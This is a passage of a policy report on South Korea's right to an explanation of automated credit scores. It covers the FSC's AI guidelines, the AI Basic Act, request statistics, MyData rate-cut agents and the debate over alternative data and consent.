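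The reviews can lead to changes. The PSI for NICE's sole-proprietor model was between 0.1 and 0.25, which the committee said needed improvement, and the company planned to finish rebuilding the model during 2025. Six of the nine companies in the regular review had received no complaints, so for the check on complaints, the committee looked mainly at their public disclosures and staff training.

KCB requires its personal score to have a KS of at least 50 and a Gini coefficient of at least 0.6, which is equivalent to an AR of 60%. These standards are higher than those the committee's report applies to sole-proprietor models. In its April 2023 disclosure, KCB marked both of its standards as met but did not publish the values.

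### The FSC's guidance on AI

The FSC first set out general principles in its AI guidelines of July 2021, which applied to financial firms and to other companies that used AI for services such as credit scoring. The guidelines let firms adjust the scope to the service and its customers. The August 2022 plan added more practical help, including a guide to developing and using AI, which the FSC and FSS issued with industry associations that month. The plan describes a checklist for services such as credit scoring and loan screening. One item is whether a chief risk officer or a committee has to approve a high-risk service before launch. The FSC also promised guidance on explainable AI for early 2023, with examples from credit scoring.

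The verification scheme for AI credit models followed in 2023. It expanded the committee's reviews in four areas:

- **Data:** whether the bureau collects non-financial data from reliable sources and checks them regularly, for instance by re-examining a business's sales figures if they change by 10% or more in a month.
- **Choice of model:** why the bureau chose its algorithm and how it selected the variables.
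- **Explanation:** whether the bureau uses explainable-AI methods and can interpret the model with them. The FSC linked this directly to the duty under Article 36-2.
- **Performance:** whether the model has overfitted, meaning that it predicts well on the data it learned from but poorly on new cases.

The third check is the most relevant to borrowers. It tests whether a bureau can explain its model, but it does not compare the letters customers receive with the calculations behind their scores.

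The FSC's revised guidelines took effect on 22 June 2026, replacing its general principles. The FSC (2026) describes them as self-regulatory and recommends that firms apply them according to their resources, their use of AI and the risk of the service. The seven principles cover governance, legality, human supervision, reliable data and models, financial stability, good faith towards consumers, and security. *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* (Libatique, 2026) reports that binding rules are under consideration. *AI 확산하는 금융권, "사전 승인에서 상시 검증으로 전환해야"* (박두호, 2026) reported on 23 June that the authorities were also preparing guidelines to bring AI within firms' internal controls.

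For technical detail, the FSS is to provide a framework for managing AI risks, and the Financial Security Institute is to provide a security guidebook. The institute has also developed an evaluation system with ten criteria, including bias and security threats. It plans to start formal evaluations in 2027 after a trial, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026).

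One of the seven principles could weaken the right to an explanation. For now, the FSC wants firms to use AI only as an aid under human supervision, and The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026) reports that final responsibility for decisions lies with employees. However, the rights in Article 36-2 apply only if no employee took part in the evaluation. If a lender had an officer help assess each applicant, it would be following the FSC's advice, but Article 36-2 would not require it to explain the result. Lenders can avoid this conflict by having staff supervise the model or the final loan decision while the computer still produces the grade alone. The FSC could also resolve the conflict by asking firms to explain AI-assisted evaluations as they do automated ones.

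### Loan screening under the AI Basic Act

The guidelines do not replace binding law. The FSC notes that firms using high-impact AI must follow South Korea's framework law on AI, known as the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

Article 2 of that Act names loan screening and hiring as examples of evaluations that can make an AI system high-impact. The system must also be able to significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, or put them at risk. A model that decides who can borrow could well meet this test, but one that suggests a small increase in a card limit might not.

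Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to prepare and carry out a plan for explanations. As far as technically possible, the plan must cover the final result, the main criteria used to reach it and an overview of the training data. Training data are the past cases from which a model learned, whereas the base information under Article 36-2 is about the applicant. An explanation under Article 34 could therefore describe the past loans used to train the model without mentioning the late payment that lowered the applicant's grade.

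The duty may also exclude some lenders. It applies to businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products or services, so a bank that buys a finished scoring system for internal use might argue that the supplier is responsible. A simple scorecard might not count as AI, although Article 36-2 covers it if a computer alone makes the evaluation.

The AI Basic Act could be most useful to applicants whose evaluation involved an employee. These applicants cannot demand an explanation under Article 36-2, but the AI Basic Act could cover them because its definition of high-impact AI does not require a computer to have acted alone. The lender could still argue that the employee's judgement made the AI's influence too small to be significant.

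## How the supervisor has promoted the right and how many people use it

Very few Koreans seem to have asked a credit bureau to explain or reconsider their score. The main evidence is a November 2022 report by the National Assembly Research Service, the South Korean parliament's research body. The report found that the vast majority of people had never used these rights. Many did not know the rights existed, according to Sim's *Don't Request Credit Score Correction When Taking a Loan*.

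### How many people asked

The Research Service counted explanation requests and objections at two bureaus, A and B.

| Period | Bureau A | Bureau B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,976 | 4,774 | 9,750 |
| 2021 | 2,184 | 4,407 | 6,591 |
| First half of 2022 | 949 | 1,685 | 2,634 |

Even if every request in 2021 came from a different person, only about one adult in 6,500 made one.

Use clearly fell, but it is hard to tell by how much because it is unclear whether the 2020 figures start in January or on 5 August, when the right took effect. If they start in August, the two bureaus together received about 2,000 requests a month in 2020, 550 a month in 2021 and 440 a month in early 2022. If they cover the whole year, the 2020 figure is about 810 a month, and some of those requests came before Article 36-2 applied. News of the 2020 law may have brought an early wave of requests, or the first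 people to ask may have found the answers unhelpful.

The counts exclude banks, card companies and other lenders. They also combine explanation requests with objections and omit the outcomes, so they don't show whether bureaus answered the requests well or rejected them.

Jang's paper has the only figures on outcomes. The bureau received 82 objections from 2020 to 2022 and accepted none. These are hard to compare with the thousands of requests in the Research Service's report, because most of those may have been requests for explanations rather than objections. In one passage, Jang also describes the objectors as people with thin credit files, so the 82 may not include anyone else. If so, people with thin files made only about 1% of the requests at either bureau, though they are about a quarter of the people the bureaus score.

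Few people had even checked their scores. Free checks at the two bureaus reached a five-year high of 1,157,608 in 2020. The Research Service estimated that this was 2.7% of adults if each person checked once. People could check up to three times a year, so the share could have been as low as 0.9%. However, the count may not include people who saw their score in a finance app.

### What the FSS changed in 2023

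The Research Service wanted the authorities, bureaus and banks to publicise the rights. Its model was the right to request a lower interest rate, which firms already had to mention on their websites and when a customer signed a loan contract.

The FSS did much the same for banks. From 16 January 2023, the document a bank uses to explain a loan to a customer had to describe the response right and how to use it. Bu reported that the FSS wanted everyone who took out a loan to receive this information. At the time, customers who wanted to use the right had to apply at a branch or, at an internet bank, by phone.

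This notice may not reach the people who need it most. Applicants whom the bank has just refused have more reason to ask for an explanation than borrowers about to sign, but those refused early on may never receive the document. The FSS could reach them by having lenders also mention the right in refusal messages.

The second measure made it easier to apply to the bureaus. NICE, KCB and SCI had accepted applications only by fax and email. They began accepting them through their websites and apps on 3 April 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Personal Credit Evaluation Response' Available on Credit Rating Agencies' Apps and Websites*. Customers could also see online how heavily loans and arrears counted in their evaluation, ask for corrections and submit favourable information.

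There is no public evidence that either measure increased use, and neither the FSS nor the bureaus appear to have published counts for any period after June 2022. Even if new counts showed fewer formal requests, more people might be receiving an explanation, because those who can see the weights on a website may no longer need to file a request. A useful report would separate online views from requests, include lenders, and give the number of corrections and changed scores.

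### Fines and sanctions

A firm that fails to provide an explanation under Article 36-2 risks an administrative fine of up to ₩30 million under Article 52 of the Credit Information Act. The FSC fines financial firms, and the Personal Information Protection Commission fines ordinary commercial companies.

The penalty provision on Article 36-2 covers only explanations and does not mention firms that ignore requests to correct base information or recalculate a score. However, a firm that breaches its correction duties under Article 38 risks a fine of the same size, which gives borrowers with wrong data another reason to use that article.

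There appear to be no published FSS sanctions, dispute decisions or court rulings over a refused explanation. This could mean that firms comply, that the FSS settles complaints informally, or that so few people request explanations that no serious dispute has arisen. Without such cases, nobody has tested the Act's grounds for refusal. A fine would punish the firm but would not give the borrower the explanation.

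### Why people ask for lower rates instead

Borrowers can request a lower interest rate when, for example, their income or credit score has improved, and they use this right far more often than the right to an explanation. They made 2.544 million requests in 2022, 3.961 million in 2023 and 3.895 million in 2024, according to the FSC figures in The Asia Business Daily's *One-Time Consent, Automatic Application"... MyData-Based Interest Rate Reduction Request Service*. Lenders accepted about a third of these requests. In the first half of 2022, the two bureaus received explanation requests and objections at an annual rate of only about 5,300.

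Awareness probably accounts for part of the difference. The FSC had lenders notify borrowers who were likely to qualify for a lower rate at least once every six months, and it published each firm's acceptance rate. But a successful rate request also saves the borrower money, while an explanation may not change the loan or its price, and better publicity for Article 36-2 would not remove that difference.

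On 26 February 2026 the FSC made it easier to request a lower interest rate by letting MyData companies apply on borrowers' behalf. A borrower consents once, and the company can then apply up to once a month, or sooner if the borrower's income or credit score improves. The company confirms once a year that the customer wants to continue. Thirteen MyData companies and 57 financial firms took part at the start.

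*Requests for Bank Rate Cuts Jump 77% in First Half* (Ye, 2026) reports the results for banks. They cover all requests for rate cuts, including those that customers made themselves.

| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.513 million | 2.679 million |
| Accepted | 418,000 | 512,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 27.6% | 19.1% |
| Interest saved | ₩72.88 billion | ₩73.43 billion |

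Banks received 1.166 million more requests but accepted only 94,000 more, or about 8% of the increase. This is consistent with software applying for people who would not have thought it worthwhile to apply themselves. Savings on household loans rose by 19.4%, so ordinary borrowers benefited, but total savings hardly changed, mainly because savings on corporate loans fell by 15.3%. Ye attributes the rise in requests to both the software and the banks' promotion of the right during this period.

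The scheme also gives some borrowers a form of explanation. When a lender refuses a request for a rate cut, the MyData company has to find out why and tell the customer what to improve, such as repaying part of a loan, clearing arrears or building a longer transaction record. The customer does not have to ask for these reasons or know whether an employee took part in the assessment. However, the reasons concern only the refused rate cut and do not include the key criteria and base information behind the customer's grade, which Article 36-2 covers.

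### Could an AI agent ask for the explanation?

Under Article 39-3, a representative can already use the response right for someone else. The FSC's July 2018 plan expected MyData companies to offer this service. These companies might, for example, ask which data a lender used to set an interest rate and have any errors corrected.

Article 39-3 covers only some steps of a dispute. It lists the request under Article 36 for the data behind a refusal, but not the later request that the bureau or registry verify those data. It also lists correction requests under Article 38, but not the appeal to the FSC. Unless the general law on representation fills these gaps, customers would have to make the verification request and the appeal themselves.

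On 25 August 2026 the FSC announced a plan for a "My AI agent" that would exercise financial rights on a consumer's behalf. MyData would then do more than display information, as 김 (2026), in *금융위, 마이데이터 '포괄주의' 전환…'My AI 에이전트' 도입*, explains. The tasks that 도 lists are:

- requesting lower interest rates;
- seeking relief for victims of voice phishing, a type of phone fraud;
- refinancing loans;
- claiming forgotten insurance money;
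- applying for government-backed funding.

Neither account of the plan mentions the right to an explanation. The tasks are presented as examples, so the FSC could still add it. Its absence is a little surprising, given the FSC's 2018 plan.

The plan builds on the automated rate requests, which the FSC says have saved about 160,000 people ₩100.3 billion, or roughly ₩627,000 each. The ₩100.3 billion is more than the banks' total for all rate requests in the first half of 2026, so it probably includes other lenders, a longer period or savings projected over a full year. The FSC wants to amend the Credit Information Act to give the agents a permanent legal basis, and to run more trials before the amendment passes. It would ban vague blanket consent but let people approve a group of tasks in advance if the purpose and time limit are clear.

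Financial firms would also need to check what a customer had authorised an agent to do. At a National Assembly forum on 7 December 2026, the lawyer Ju Min-seok proposed a digital power of attorney for this, as 박두호 reported. Ju would require an extra confirmation for transactions that create a contract, such as opening a deposit account or taking out a new loan, but not for the use of legal rights, such as a rate request. An explanation request creates no contract, so under this proposal an agent could make one without the extra confirmation.

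Agents could be more useful for requesting explanations than for requesting rate cuts. A lender can reject a rate-cut request on its merits, but it must explain an automated evaluation to anyone who asks, unless it has a ground for refusal. An agent could request an explanation after every rejected loan application and compare different lenders' answers. It would have to be selective, because monthly requests about the same transaction could reach BC Card's limit on repeated requests by the third month.

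### The dispute over alternative data and consent

Wider use of alternative data may help people with little credit history more than a better explanation of their current score would. At the end of 2022, KCB counted 12.09 million people who had not borrowed or used a credit card for three years. According to Jang's paper, only 1,373 of them scored 800 or more, while 8.85 million scored between 600 and 749. For most of them, the explanation would be that they had too little credit history, which they may already know.

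Alternative credit scoring is meant to fill this gap using data on phone and utility bills, rent, taxes, spending and activity on online platforms. Jang cites an American study from 2006 in which a model that included phone, electricity or gas payments predicted repayment better and raised loan approvals by about 10%. Although the study is old and foreign, its idea applies in Korea too, since someone who has never had a loan may still have paid their phone bill on time for years.

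Lenders need people's permission to collect much of this information. In June 2026 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) began work on looser consent rules. In the FSC's *Vice Chairman holds meeting on seeking improvements to personal credit data consent* (2026), Vice Chairman Kwon Dae-young argues that the consent system has hardly changed since 1995 and that applying it too strictly often weakens people's control over their data in practice. The document quotes no new rule. The FSC also argues that consumers tire of giving advance consent for one item after another, according to 채. One of its aims is to introduce alternative credit scoring, according to the newspaper report *금융위, 개인신용정보 동의제도 유연화* (2026).

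The disagreements came out at a public debate on inclusive finance on 17 June, which 홍지희 (2026), in *금융감독당국·금융권, 대안신용평가 개편 온도차 뚜렷*, describes:

- **FSS:** Deputy Governor Lee Se-hoon sympathised with the goal but thought it hard to apply at the bank counter. Lenders have limited credit information, so Lee considered some refusals unavoidable.
- **Banks:** Ko Seok-heon of Shinhan Financial Group noted that borrowers with middling or low credit are more likely to fall behind and that lenders bear the losses. Ko asked for financial incentives and more freedom to use data. Park Hyun-yong of SBI Savings Bank mentioned the cost of buying data and the difficulty of obtaining consent.
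- **Consumer side:** Park Ki-tae, a lawyer who handles personal insolvency, warned that looser rules could lead to more data leaks. Park argued that financial firms should accept responsibility for the risk, including the cost of security.
- **FSC:** An official expected a compromise rather than unanimous agreement.

Consent is only part of the lenders' problem. Better data could help a bank that refuses people with little credit history because it cannot tell who will repay. But if the bank already expects many of them to default, more data may only confirm its decision. Ko's request for incentives suggests that banks see the cost of lending to riskier customers as a separate obstacle.

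In a report that 홍지희 cites, Chung Yoon-young of the Hana Institute of Finance warned that models using alternative data could give unfair results for older people, those on low incomes and people in rural areas, because these groups use digital services less. Someone who pays in cash at a local market leaves a smaller record than someone who shops online, even if both pay every bill.

In an earlier case, Shinhan Bank used education to score loan applicants. From 2008 it gave them 13 points if they had only finished high school and 54 if they had a master's degree or doctorate. The state's Board of Audit and Inspection found that by 2011 the bank had refused loans to 14,138 people because of their low education, or 31.9% of those refused. Another 73,796 borrowers, 48.7% of the total, had paid more interest for the same reason. Jang reports that the board also criticised the FSS for failing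 to act. The Financial Consumer Protection Act now prohibits discrimination based on education.

Under Article 36-2, a borrower in the same position today could ask for the key criteria and might learn that education was one of them. But that explanation could not show how the model had treated tens of thousands of other borrowers, which auditors found by examining the bank's records as a whole.

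Korea Credit Information Services, the central registry, presented its own AI credit scoring system in November 2026. The registry wants to reach people whom existing financial support misses, according to 이데일리's *AI 신용평가부터 금융 특화 언어모델까지…신용정보원, 7개 솔루션 공개* (2026). The registry also runs the verification committee. If a bureau adopted this system, the committee would have to judge the registry's work, so an outside reviewer would be better.

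Looser consent rules would change what people with little credit history need from Article 36-2. They can now submit proof of rent or insurance payments themselves, but they have no express right to a new score. If lenders could collect such records more freely, these people might benefit without doing anything. But they would also be less likely to know which records a lender had used, and the overview of base information could become their main way to find out.
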